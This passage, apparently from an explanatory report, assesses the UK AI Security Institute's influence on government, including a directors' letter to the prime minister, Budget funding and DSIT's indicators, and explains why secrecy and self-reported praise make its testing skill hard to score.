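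Few units of about 200 people have this much influence, which should help the institute keep its experts if Gailmard and Patty are right. But the influence has limits. Burnham asked companies to be open about risks and offered them the institute's help with independent testing, but he did not announce a power to make them accept it. The government's further £500 million for AI testing and cyber defence came from the Budget, so it can't be credited to the letter.

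The letter is much weaker evidence of skill. A prime minister may listen to advisers because they are right, because they are easy to reach or because they support what he already wants to do. Burnham had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter's date. The directors' admission of uncertainty is a good sign, since people seeking attention might have left it out. But a broad warning about the future can't show whether the institute's staff notice things that developers miss. The American centre had the opposite problem in 2026, when it worked quickly but had little influence.

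### Why nobody can give the bodies a score

Much of the relevant work is secret, for good reasons. The AI Security Institute withholds the details of its most dangerous tests to prevent misuse. It also presents many results as trends across models and avoids comparing developers, so readers can't check whether it judged a particular model correctly.

The bodies and their parent departments also write most of the accounts of their success. In 2024 Ilott and Leung already called the institute's tests world leading. Beaumont (2025), writing as director in *Our 2025 year in review*, said he was "incredibly proud" of its people. In 2026 DSIT described the institute as the world's leading government capability of its kind. This praise may be accurate, but it is equally high every year, so it can't show whether the work is getting better or worse.

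No agreed measure of quality exists to replace it. DSIT placed the institute under its goal of making technology trustworthy. Its one main indicator for that goal was the share of adults who had recently seen potentially harmful material online, which was 66 per cent in mid-2025. This does not measure the quality of AI testing, yet the department planned to spend £240 million on the institute, apparently over four years.
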